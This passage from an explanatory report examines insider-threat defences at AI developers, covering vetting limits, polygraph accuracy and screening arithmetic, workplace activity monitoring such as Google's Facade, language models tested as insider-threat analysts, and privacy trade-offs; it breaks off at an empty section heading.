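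A company can guard against impostors by having someone meet the applicant, examine an original identity document and hand over the laptop in person, which costs little compared with a full investigation. The American clearance process is better protected because it includes fingerprinting and may include interviews with people who have known the candidate. But a trained agent who applies under their own name, with a genuine doctorate and a real employment history, would pass all of these checks, because they detect only impostors.

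### How far a few cases can be generalised

Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal after the OpenAI arrest that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He gave no basis for the figure, and no one outside the companies could have one. For example, two known insiders among a hypothetical 10,000 employees with sensitive access would imply a true rate of two in 10,000 if companies catch every insider, but 20 in 10,000 if they catch one in ten. There is no public evidence of what share they catch, and the companies do not publish how many employees have sensitive access.

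The known cases are also unrepresentative. Ding gave a public talk about his company, and whoever planted the recorder left it where a colleague could find it. An employee who explains a training method to a friend over dinner leaves no device or log entry. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly, especially before going public. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that AI insiders are mostly engineers who copy files, or mostly foreign citizens, because those may be the people who get caught or whom prosecutors choose to charge.

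### What the companies do now

AI developers have begun to hire people with counter-intelligence experience. Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, told Reuters that the leading developers have openly advertised such jobs only in the last couple of years, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. In November 2026 OpenAI was looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Paul Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. Such appointments may bring good advice, but they don't show how closely either company checks its engineers.

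Training seems to reach more of the staff. In one scenario that OpenAI presents to employees, a spy with a child keeps turning up at a playground and asks a parent about work. OpenAI also warns staff about people who offer money or romance. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is sensible protection against recruitment and careless talk, and it may encourage an honest employee to report an approach. It would not have stopped Ding, who did not need a recruiter to persuade him.

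Executives may be the least protected employees. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that a spy will ensnare one of their leaders. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder said that security teams "don't have a veto" over how a chief executive lives.

Little is known about how AI companies vet the people they hire. OpenAI says it has a security team with experience of insider risk. The nearest thing to a common standard is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded. The *Issue Brief* draws on members' published practices and on talks with their security experts. For insider threats, it recommends giving people only the access they need, requiring two or more administrators to approve critical actions, keeping records of permissions up to date, labelling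 sensitive data, watching for unusual activity and training staff to hold each other to account. It does not list background checks. Members may well carry them out anyway, since large American employers commonly do, but outsiders cannot tell whether the checks cover more than criminal records or are repeated after someone starts work.

### Complaints about access at OpenAI

The most detailed criticism of a developer's internal security comes from people who worked at OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns with senior leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some had the impression that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the technical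 details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have offered some protection, but an AI agent can now search through it.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It says the repository does not contain all its code, or the model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five agreed that access had narrowed. According to another insider account, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August 2026. The former employees' claims are anonymous and partly out of date, and people who leave a company in frustration may remember it at its worst. But OpenAI is unlikely to have reassigned so many engineers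 if it thought its systems were already secure.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition for the difficulty, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Open discussion also helps the companies recruit, because many researchers come from universities and expect it. The Manhattan Project faced the same choice between compartmentalising information and working quickly.

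Broad access increases the damage from every vetting failure, and from outside intrusions as well. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. The employees had done nothing disloyal, and even the most thorough background investigation would not have kept the intruders out. Tighter limits on each account's access would have reduced what the researchers could see and what a dishonest employee could have stolen.

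## Polygraph studies and the arithmetic of screening

Histories of known insiders leave out the innocent people the same checks would have flagged. Controlled studies include them, and the researchers know which participants are lying. Researchers have tested the polygraph, or lie detector, this way more than any other screening tool.

A polygraph records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In the most widely used version, the comparison question test, some questions are about the matter under investigation ("Did you take the file home?") and others are about ordinary misdeeds that few people can deny with full confidence. Examiners expect liars to react more strongly to the first kind and truthful people to react more strongly to the second. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, so an honest person who fears a false accusation may respond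 to the question about the file just as a thief would.

### The 2003 review

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether polygraph testing was accurate enough to screen staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Like AI developers, these laboratories employ scientists who are hard to replace and know valuable secrets.

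The committee found 57 studies good enough to use, though it thought most of them weak. The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mainly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. Typically, researchers had some participants commit a mock crime and deny it, then had examiners test them alongside innocent participants. The groups were small, with a median of 48 people. Another seven datasets, covering 582 tests, came from real investigations in which a confession or strong evidence later showed who was lying.

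To compare the studies, the National Research Council used an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. The share of correct verdicts also depends on where examiners set the threshold for failing and on how many people are lying, so an index of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the verdicts were right. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

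The committee concluded that polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It refused to extend this conclusion to employee screening.

Participants in a mock crime know exactly what they did. An examiner screening staff has no particular crime to ask about and must use general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to someone unauthorised. An engineer who once complained to her husband about a failed training run may not know how to answer honestly. The participants also had little at stake, unlike an employee who could lose a career. Few had training in how to defeat the test, which a foreign intelligence service might provide. Screening job applicants differs further from the studies because the examiner asks about past conduct, such as drug use, to predict quite different conduct,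 such as spying. The committee found no plausible theory connecting the two.

The few studies that simulated screening were not reassuring. In one study of a test for espionage and sabotage, examiners caught about 85% of the liars and cleared about 78% of the truthful. But when a truthful person failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation and drop that person from the results, which made the test look more accurate than it was. In another experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and the tests had an accuracy index of 0.81. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcy and marijuana, which are much easier to verify than espionage.

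Several of these studies also found that examiners could not reliably tell which question a person had lied about. This matters because examiners follow up a suspicious chart by questioning the person. A spy might admit to a minor breach of the rules, satisfy the examiner and go back to work.

### The dispute since 2003

The main defence of the test's accuracy is *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). It combined 138 datasets, 43% of which appeared after the search for the 2003 review ended. On average, the test caught 87.9% of liars and cleared 84.3% of truthful people, but Honts and his colleagues call these pooled figures suspect because the studies used different scoring rules and thresholds.

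They found that the test was more accurate when participants had more at stake. The correlation between test results and the truth was 0.61 in studies that offered no incentive, 0.65 in those with some reward or penalty, and 0.76 when the consequences were real. If fear of failing ruined the test for innocent people, accuracy should have fallen as the stakes rose.

However, the studies of tests with real consequences mostly relied on confessions to establish who was guilty, and confessions often follow failed tests. A liar who passes is less likely to be questioned further or to confess, so the case may never enter a study. This removes some of the test's worst errors from the data, and the National Research Council had warned about this bias. Honts and colleagues accept that the field studies are too alike in method. One of the three researchers worked for Converus, a company that sells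 lie-detection tests, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the newer research and reached the opposite view, concluding that the test still had a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. Honts and colleagues reject most of their arguments as speculation. But the dispute is mainly about criminal investigations, and Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening tests from their analysis.

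The Pentagon has budgeted $31 million for a polygraph project that includes AI scoring and cameras that detect changes in blood flow, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). An official said in July that the department's deception-detection models had been trained mainly on laboratory studies of volunteers, so they may have the same weakness as the older research. DCSA has since said that its current work does not use large language models or analyse faces or voices.

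### Admissions and deterrence

Security officials often defend the polygraph by pointing to the disqualifying conduct it uncovers. Several agencies told the National Research Council that it revealed more of this conduct than background checks did. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, describes how this happens in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026). An examiner suggests the chart shows something odd, and a strong applicant volunteers an old relationship or drug use from decades ago. O'Neill thinks the test is powerful because it gets people to confess.

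Some of these admissions may matter, but they do not show that the polygraph can detect lies. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when they are connected to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. Confessions also depend on who is being tested, since a nervous graduate may admit to smoking cannabis but a trained agent has good reason to say nothing.

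The committee thought that fear of the test probably also deters some people from spying or applying for secret work, but it found almost no research on this. Deterrence depends on people believing that the test works, but that belief is dangerous among security staff. The committee found that many officials treated anyone who passed as cleared of suspicion, yet Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

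Failed tests can also disrupt careers. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved cases, and some of the officers involved were effectively suspended for years. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen staff without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

### From a failed test to a guilty person

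Failing even an accurate test can be weak evidence of spying when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The strength of that evidence depends on three numbers: the base rate *p*, the share of people tested who are spies; the detection rate *d*, the share of spies who fail; and the false positive rate *f*, the share of innocent people who fail.

In a workforce of *N* people there are *pN* spies, of whom *dpN* fail the test. There are (1 − *p*)*N* innocent people, of whom *f*(1 − *p*)*N* fail. Dividing the spies who fail by everyone who fails, and cancelling *N*, gives:

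chance that a person who fails is a spy = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The National Research Council considered an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than any real screening test would achieve. It compared a "suspicious" threshold, which catches most spies, with a "friendly" one, which flags few innocent people.

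| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 (16%) | 39 of 9,990 (0.39%) |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 8 in 1,606 (0.5%) | 2 in 41 (4.9%) |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 2 in 8,394 (0.02%) | 8 in 9,959 (0.08%) |

The formula gives the same answers. At the suspicious threshold, *pd* is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008, and (1 − *p*)*f* is 0.999 × 0.16, or about 0.16. Dividing 0.0008 by their sum gives 0.5%, so about 200 innocent people fail for every spy who does. At the friendly threshold, about 20 innocent people fail for every spy who does, but eight of the ten spies pass.

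The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since at this threshold it lowers the probability that they are one only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

The dispute over accuracy makes little difference here. With the more favourable rates from Honts and colleagues, about 8.8 of the 10 spies would fail along with 1,568 innocent people, so roughly one in 180 of those who failed would be a spy. The base rate matters much more. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, 83% of those who failed at the suspicious threshold would be guilty. A detective could therefore be right to find the polygraph useful even if a personnel officer is right to find it of little use for screening.

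Agencies that screen staff seem to prefer the friendly threshold. In one Defense Department programme, only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantial. In 2026 the Pentagon gave polygraphs to dozens of senior officials to find out who had leaked secrets about munitions, and none failed the questions about leaking to the media, according to Newsbomb's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek report on coverage by CBS. If 50 innocent people took a test with a 16% false positive rate, the chance that all would pass is about one in 6,000. So the examiners were probably using a threshold closer to the friendly one, at which a real leaker would pass four times in five.

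### One insider among 5,000 staff

The same reasoning applies to continuous vetting. Suppose a foreign service has recruited one of an AI company's 5,000 staff. At the Performance Accountability Council's rate of 1.13 actionable alerts per hundred people per quarter, the company would get about 226 alerts a year, or roughly one each working day, which a small security team could handle. A single round of polygraph tests at the suspicious threshold would flag about 800 innocent employees.

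The chance that an alert was caused by the insider depends on how likely the insider is to cause one, which nobody knows. If the insider is certain to cause exactly one alert during the year, an investigator who opens one of the 226 files at random has a one in 226 chance of finding the insider. If the insider has only an even chance of causing an alert, the investigator's chance falls to about one in 450. If insiders cause alerts no more often than their colleagues do, it is one in 5,000, the same as for a name picked at random from the staff directory.

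A second check can improve these odds considerably. Suppose the company reviews the file transfers of everyone who has an alert, and the review flags 80% of insiders and 5% of innocent staff (both rates are invented). If the insider is certain to have caused one of the 226 alerts, the review will flag, on average, 0.8 insiders and about 11 of the 225 innocent people. An investigator then has about 12 serious cases a year, each with about a one in 15 chance of involving the insider.

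| Insider's chance of causing an alert in the year | Chance that one alert concerns the insider | Chance after the review also flags the person | Chance that both checks flag the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 226 | 1 in 15 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 in 450 | 1 in 29 | 40% |
| 4.5% (same as colleagues) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 310 | 3.6% |

Each further check clears innocent people but, as the last column shows, also gives the insider another chance to pass. If the company reviews only people who already have an alert, an insider with clean official records never reaches the second check. The company could instead investigate anyone flagged by either check. This would catch more insiders but add about 240 innocent people to the list, because 5% of the whole workforce would fail the review.

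The improvement also requires the two checks to be independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the other. A debt alert and a credit report are not independent, since both may reflect the same event, such as a divorce. A reviewer who knows about the alert may also read more into an ordinary download. If the reviewer therefore flagged a third of the innocent people instead of 5%, 75 of them would remain, and the chance that a flagged person is guilty would fall from one in 15 to about one in 95. The company could reduce this risk by having the transfers reviewed by someone who doesn't know about the alert.

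The National Research Council noted that doctors often follow an inexpensive, fallible screening test with a more accurate one. It found no such second test for the polygraph, so the only follow-up available to agencies is a full investigation of everyone who fails. It therefore advised that a failed test should at most prompt an investigation and never be the sole reason for dismissal. The same rule makes sense for alerts when 225 of the 226 concern innocent staff.

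The 226 alerts include both drunk driving and much rarer events, such as an unexplained payment from a foreign company. Suppose that only one innocent employee in 5,000 receives such a payment in a year, while an insider has a 10% chance of being caught with one. An alert of this kind would then have about a one in 11 chance of concerning the insider, even before a second check. But the insider would cause no such alert nine times out of ten. The federal rate may also not suit an AI company, whose well-paid engineers may have fewer overdue debts and more foreign travel than government staff.

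### The race between detection and harm

An alert about the right person still has to arrive before the damage. A simple model treats this as a race between the alert and the harm that begins when the insider decides to act. The average wait is *T*_alert for the alert and *T*_harm for the harm. For now, the model assumes that the insider creates a record that the checks can read.

Suppose both waits are independent and exponential, which means that the event is equally likely to happen on any day, however long the wait has already been. The daily chance of an alert is then about 1/*T*_alert, and the daily chance of harm about 1/*T*_harm. The chance that the alert comes first is its share of the two:

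(1/*T*_alert) / (1/*T*_alert + 1/*T*_harm) = *T*_harm / (*T*_alert + *T*_harm)

The official figures do not include the wait for an alert, so we assume it averages 90 days. If the harm takes three years on average, the chance that the alert comes first is 1,095/1,185, or about 92%. If the harm takes ten days on average, the chance is 10/100, or 10%.

If removing the person's access takes another 30 days on average, again exponentially distributed, the company must also complete the removal before the harm occurs, so the first chance is multiplied by *T*_harm / (30 + *T*_harm). The final column below also assumes that only half of insiders leave a record, rather than all of them.

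| Average time to harm | Alert comes first | Access removed first | Access removed first, if half of insiders leave a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 92% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 year | 80% | 74% | 37% |
| 90 days | 50% | 38% | 19% |
| 10 days | 10% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

These figures understate the value of an alert about a spy who works for years, because the harm accumulates. If someone passes equally valuable documents every month for nine years, less than 3% of the damage occurs in the first 90 days, so an alert at that point still prevents nearly all of it. Copying a file of model weights, however, does all the damage at once, so an alert that comes afterwards prevents none of it.

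If a theft takes ten days on average, the alert would have to arrive in about a day on average to come first nine times out of ten, and that allows no time to remove access. An arrest might produce an alert that quickly through the FBI's fingerprint service, but few thefts follow an arrest. A developer has more control over how long a theft takes. If limits on copying stretched the average theft from ten days to 100, the alert would come first 53% of the time instead of 10%. Cutting the average alert delay from 90 days to nine would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the two times matters.

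The exponential assumption overstates the chance that an alert arrives before the harm when thefts are quick. It allows some alerts to arrive on the first day, whereas a debt may need months to become overdue. If every alert took exactly 90 days and the time to harm still averaged ten days, that chance would drop from 10% to about one in 8,000. For harm that takes three years on average, the same change makes almost no difference. The time to an alert and the time to harm may also not be independent. An insider who learns of an alert, perhaps because an investigator asks for an interview, may copy the file that evening.

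The model can also underestimate the chance that an alert arrives in time, because some warning signs appear before the insider has decided to do anything. Suppose an engineer's debts reach the credit files six months before a recruiter finds him. If alerts take 90 days on average, there is an 86% chance that the alert arrives before the recruiter finds him, and an 88% chance that it arrives before he finishes a theft that takes ten days on average. Before he meets the recruiter, though, he has stolen nothing, so a review of his file transfers would find nothing wrong. His alert would look much like the other 225 that the company receives that year.

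## Monitoring behaviour at work

Record checks can find only what an outside body, such as a court or a bank, has recorded. Activity monitoring uses the employer's own records of what people do on its systems and premises. Google's network history, for example, contained Linwei Ding's uploads, which no police or credit file would have mentioned. Monitoring can therefore expose insiders whose official records are clean, including people who act out of conviction or under threat, if their behaviour at work is unusual for their job.

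Monitoring can also catch carelessness, which vetting mostly misses. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) mentions a controversy at CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agency's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exemption. A log of uploads would record this kind of mistake, which a background investigation could not have predicted.

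### From logs to a decision

Monitoring starts with software on laptops and servers that records logins, opened files, emails, printing and copies to removable drives. At one organisation that supplied data for research in 2012, such software recorded about 1,000 events per person per working day.

Monitoring produces more records than anyone can read, so software has to pick out the events worth an analyst's time. It builds a baseline of normal activity and scores departures from it. Suppose an engineer usually opens about 40 files a day but opens 400 on Tuesday. That is very unusual for her, but if her team moved its code to a new system that day, everyone on it may have opened hundreds of files. Comparing her with her peers avoids that false alarm but creates others for people whose jobs differ from their colleagues', so a good system makes both comparisons.

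A high score means only that something is unusual, and personnel and travel records may explain it. A login from Singapore is alarming if the engineer should be in California, but not if she is on an approved trip. A transfer to a new team would explain why she is opening unfamiliar files, while a resignation letter would make a large download more worrying. Personnel files may also show some of the stressors in the critical path model, such as a disciplinary dispute, which can help an analyst decide which unusual activity to examine first.

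An analyst then reviews the highest scores and looks for a legitimate reason for the activity. If there isn't one, the company can talk to the employee, restrict her access or open an inquiry. A conversation is the fairest response to a probable mistake. But if the files are model weights, the company should probably suspend her access first, because it can reverse a suspension but not a theft. Google did not lock Ding's laptop until nearly four weeks after it detected his upload.

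### What the US government requires

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning's leak. The order, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), requires agencies with access to classified information to run programmes that detect insider threats. It also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop a government-wide approach. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) followed.

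Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), an agency must put a senior official in charge of its insider threat programme, staff the programme, train employees, give the programme access to relevant information and monitor user activity on networks. It must also bring the results together so that somebody can analyse them and respond, which addresses the scattering of evidence that Martin described.

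Companies with clearances for classified work must run such programmes too, as DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026) reminded them in May. But the rules exist to protect classified information, so they do not require an AI developer to monitor access to unclassified model weights. Having a programme also does not guarantee that it works. Jack Teixeira leaked classified documents more than ten years after the order, although members of his unit had noticed what he was reading.

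### Invented insiders in real data

Researchers rarely have data on real insiders, so DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for tests with invented ones. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe early results in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013). An unnamed organisation supplied anonymised records of about 5,500 people's computer activity. A separate team, led by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT security division, wrote scenarios based on known cases and added the invented insiders' actions to the records of suitable real users. The researchers then had to find these insiders without knowing who they were or what they had done.

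In September 2012 there were 13 invented insiders, active on 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers' detectors ranked user-days from most to least suspicious. Two of the detectors performed very differently:

| Detector | Accuracy index | Malicious days in the top 500 | Malicious days in the top 5,000 |
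|---|---|---|---|
| General, comparing each day with the person's other days | 0.970 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| Specialised, looking for the leader of a group of thieves | 0.806 | 43 of 98 | 48 of 98 |

The accuracy index is the same as in the polygraph studies, applied here to malicious and ordinary days. The general detector did far better on this index, but an analyst who could review only 500 days would have found many more malicious ones with the specialised detector. That detector had the advantage of looking for roughly the right crime, and it ignored a third of the malicious days because they did not fit its assumptions.

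False alarms were a serious problem. Of the 5,000 user-days that the general detector ranked highest, 4,928 belonged to presumably innocent staff. Those 4,928 were between 3% and 4% of all ordinary user-days that month, and checking all 5,000 would have required more than 160 reviews a day.

An analyst does not need to find every malicious day, however, because one good lead can expose the rest. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 months of work and 54 staged incidents. In October 2012, the best detector ranked a day from one group of conspirators 13th and a day from a second group 17th, out of about 150,000, so an analyst working down the list would have found both groups within 17 reviews. But the researchers learned which detector was best only afterwards, and the best one varied from month to month. They therefore combined the detectors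 into a single ranking, whose accuracy index ranged from 0.75 to 0.93.

Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the true false alarm rate, because nobody knew for certain that the real employees were innocent. Their research system could also take 20 days to process a month's data, which is long enough for a quick thief to finish stealing. But a version meant for security staff produced new scores every week.

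### Google's detector

Google has used a more precise system, Facade, since 2018. As Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues explain in *Facade* (2024), when an employee opens a document, the system compares the people the employee meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with to the people who have opened the document before, without reading the document itself. If the two groups have little in common, Facade gives the access a high anomaly score.

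The system needs no examples of theft to learn from. Its developers take real actions, pair them with randomly chosen employees, and train the system to distinguish these false pairs from the real ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal system trained this way would rank events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action | context) / P(action)

Lift is P(action | context) divided by P(action), where P(action) is how often the action occurs among all staff and P(action | context) is how often it occurs among people with the same role and colleagues as the employee. Suppose one in a million of all document accesses is to a particular chip design. If the figure for people like the employee is one in 10,000, the lift is 100 and the access is unremarkable. If it is one in 100 million, the lift is 0.01 and the access is suspicious. Opening a document that few people open is therefore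 not suspicious in itself.

To test Facade, 15 employees each spent two weeks posing as insiders. They used their existing access to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. If analysts had reviewed the ten people Facade ranked most suspicious each day, out of more than 100,000, they would have found three or four of the 15. Less than 0.01% of the workforce would have been wrongly flagged each day. Even so, two weeks of reviews would have covered about 140 people, or roughly 40 for every insider found.

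Finding three or four out of 15 is a modest result, and the test favoured Facade in some ways. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise any insider they reviewed. The volunteers were also looking outside their own field, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to detect. It cannot detect the misuse of files that belong to a person's own job, so Google relies on other defences for that. Google was already using Facade when Ding began copying files in 2022. No public source shows how it scored him, but his job gave him access to the designs he took, so Facade may have been unable to detect the theft.

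A smaller developer could review people further down the list. With 5,000 staff, ten reviews a day would cover 0.2% of the workforce instead of 0.01%. This should catch more insiders, but each innocent employee would also be reviewed more often.

### Why scores on synthetic data mislead

Few researchers can use data like Google's, so many rely on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which Carnegie Mellon generated by computer. They often report results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious cases that the detector flags):

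F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detectors score an average of 0.99 out of 1 on the CERT data but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset.

The CERT scores are probably high because the dataset's innocent employees are too predictable. A program generated their behaviour by random sampling, so they do fewer of the odd but harmless things that set off false alarms in a real company. In *Chimera* (2025), the study that produced ChimeraLog, experts rated the realism of entries from several datasets and consistently gave CERT low marks. Most of CERT's text is meaningless combinations of words. ChimeraLog is simulated too, so the score of 0.83 may also be too high.

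Even on such easy data, detectors often have false positive rates of around 1%, according to Kantchelian and colleagues. At that rate, a company that logs 10 million events a day would get 100,000 false alarms daily.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) wrongly describes the CERT dataset as real company data. Its best system reduced false positives from about 80 a day to about six and found 81% of the insiders, but 42% of the people it flagged were innocent. These figures are useful for comparing two methods on the same data, but a company could not use them to predict how many of its own staff the system would flag.

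### Language models as analysts

Language models can read messages, work tickets and access logs together, so researchers have begun to test whether they can detect insider threats. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on a synthetic set of 381 normal logs and four from insiders. A model that called every log in this set normal would have been 99% accurate. Both models found all four insider logs, but GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms. The study reports a false alarm rate of slightly over 10% for one of the models. At that rate, the model would flag about 38 normal logs along with the four from insiders, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false.

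Flynt simulated 51 days at a company with three problem employees: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. He tested ten models, first on records from before any misconduct had started. Most flagged one of 48 innocent employees, or about 2%, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81%. At a company of 5,000, a 2% rate would put about 100 innocent people under suspicion.

All ten models then identified the disgruntled and malicious employees. Eight also accused an innocent man whose account the malicious employee had taken over. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because he had been working normally on his own devices while somebody used his account from another device. The main scores left out the careless employee, whose single mistake needed a separate kind of check.

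The trial is too small to rank the models reliably, since a perfect score meant finding two people and clearing one. Newer models may avoid this mistake, but it would be a serious one at an AI company. When outside researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, a detector with this weakness could have made those employees look suspicious.

Analysts also need to know why a model has flagged someone, but it is unclear how far they can trust its explanations. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports results that held up in two of seven runs with small detectors built on CERT data, failed to replicate in three, and were inconclusive in two. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed AI tools for nuclear security in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* and warn that people may rely on these tools even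 when the tools are wrong. They want the tools to support human judgement rather than replace it, and staff to be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood.

### Why AI research is hard to baseline

Of these tests, only Google's took place at an AI developer, and it covered the whole company, not just its AI researchers. Much of what would look alarming at a bank is routine in AI research. Training runs regularly save copies of a model's weights, so moving terabytes between storage systems is normal. Runs can fail at any hour, and an engineer may log in at 3 a.m. to restart one. Researchers read code from many projects to reuse a method or trace a fault, and in a large shared repository it is hard to identify which code is outside someone's job. Projects also change quickly, so a baseline from last month may be based on work that has already ended.

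AI agents make monitoring harder. If an engineer asks an agent to search the repository, it may open thousands of files in her name within minutes. Facade doesn't cover agents, because it represents each user by their colleagues and an agent has no colleagues in the usual sense. Developers could give each agent its own identity in the logs and record who instructed it, which would at least separate the engineer's actions from the agent's.

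A developer can also make monitoring easier by changing how people work. Many engineers have a reason to read code, but very few need to move a full set of weights out of the systems that run the model. If the company keeps the weights in a few places and permits exports only through an approved process, any other transfer deserves an immediate response, whatever that person's usual behaviour. This helps much less with algorithmic secrets, which researchers need to know to do their jobs.

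### Reports by colleagues

Colleagues can notice things that don't appear in logs, such as fear, sudden bitterness, a hidden recorder or a request to scan someone else's badge.

People may keep quiet because they are unsure whether what they saw matters, doubt that anyone will act on it, or worry about ruining a friend's career. Participants in the PERSEREC focus groups were more willing to report conduct clearly connected to security, so a company should give specific examples of such conduct. "Tell us if someone asks you to scan their badge" is much easier to follow than an instruction to look out for unusual behaviour.

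How a company responds to a report probably matters just as much. Staff have more reason to mention a colleague's debts if they expect the company to offer help rather than dismissal. They also need confidentiality and a way to report a manager without going through that manager. Confidentiality agreements should state plainly that they allow such reports, since a cautious employee may assume the opposite.

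Support may also keep some employees from becoming insider threats. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore et al., 2016), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, reports an exploratory survey of organisations that linked higher perceived organisational support to less insider misconduct. Perceived organisational support is employees' belief that their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing. The link may not be causal, since well-managed organisations may have both happier staff and better security. But treating staff well is worth doing even if it doesn't reduce misconduct, and it doesn't produce false alarms as detection systems do.

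### Privacy, law and trust

Monitoring collects information about thousands of innocent people to find a few guilty ones. Work logs can reveal an illness, a job search or an attempt to organise a union, and they reveal more when a company combines them with personnel and travel records. The combined file is also a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service that stole it would have a list of employees with debts and grievances.

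Legal limits on workplace monitoring vary by country. American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems, but some states require them to notify staff. Federal labour law also protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and conditions with each other, even if they do not belong to a union. European data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and German works councils have a say over monitoring technology. A developer with offices in San Francisco and Munich may therefore be unable to run the same programme in both.

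Google's Facade system suggests that monitoring can be limited and still useful. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Facade excludes personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings, and Google explains the method to its staff. Google also checks that certain groups of employees are not over-represented among those flagged. This check is especially important at AI developers, where foreign-born researchers may travel more often and keep unusual hours to speak to relatives or colleagues abroad.

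Moore and colleagues warned that relying too heavily on controls and punishment can make insider threats worse. This is a particular risk for AI developers, because a researcher who resents being watched can easily join a rival and will take years of knowledge along. Staff with concerns about safety may also fear that the company will use its logs to find out who spoke to a regulator. An independent record of who searches the logs, and why, would make such misuse easier to detect.

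Monitoring is easier to justify for the few systems that hold model weights than for everyone's private messages. An unexplained transfer of weights is strong evidence that something is wrong, while resentful messages are weak evidence, because plenty of loyal employees complain about their managers. Reading those messages could also deprive the company of information it can't get any other way. If a foreign government threatens an employee's family, she may be the only person at work who knows, and she is less likely to ask for help if she thinks the company is already keeping a file on her.

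## Coercion, recruitment and foreign ties

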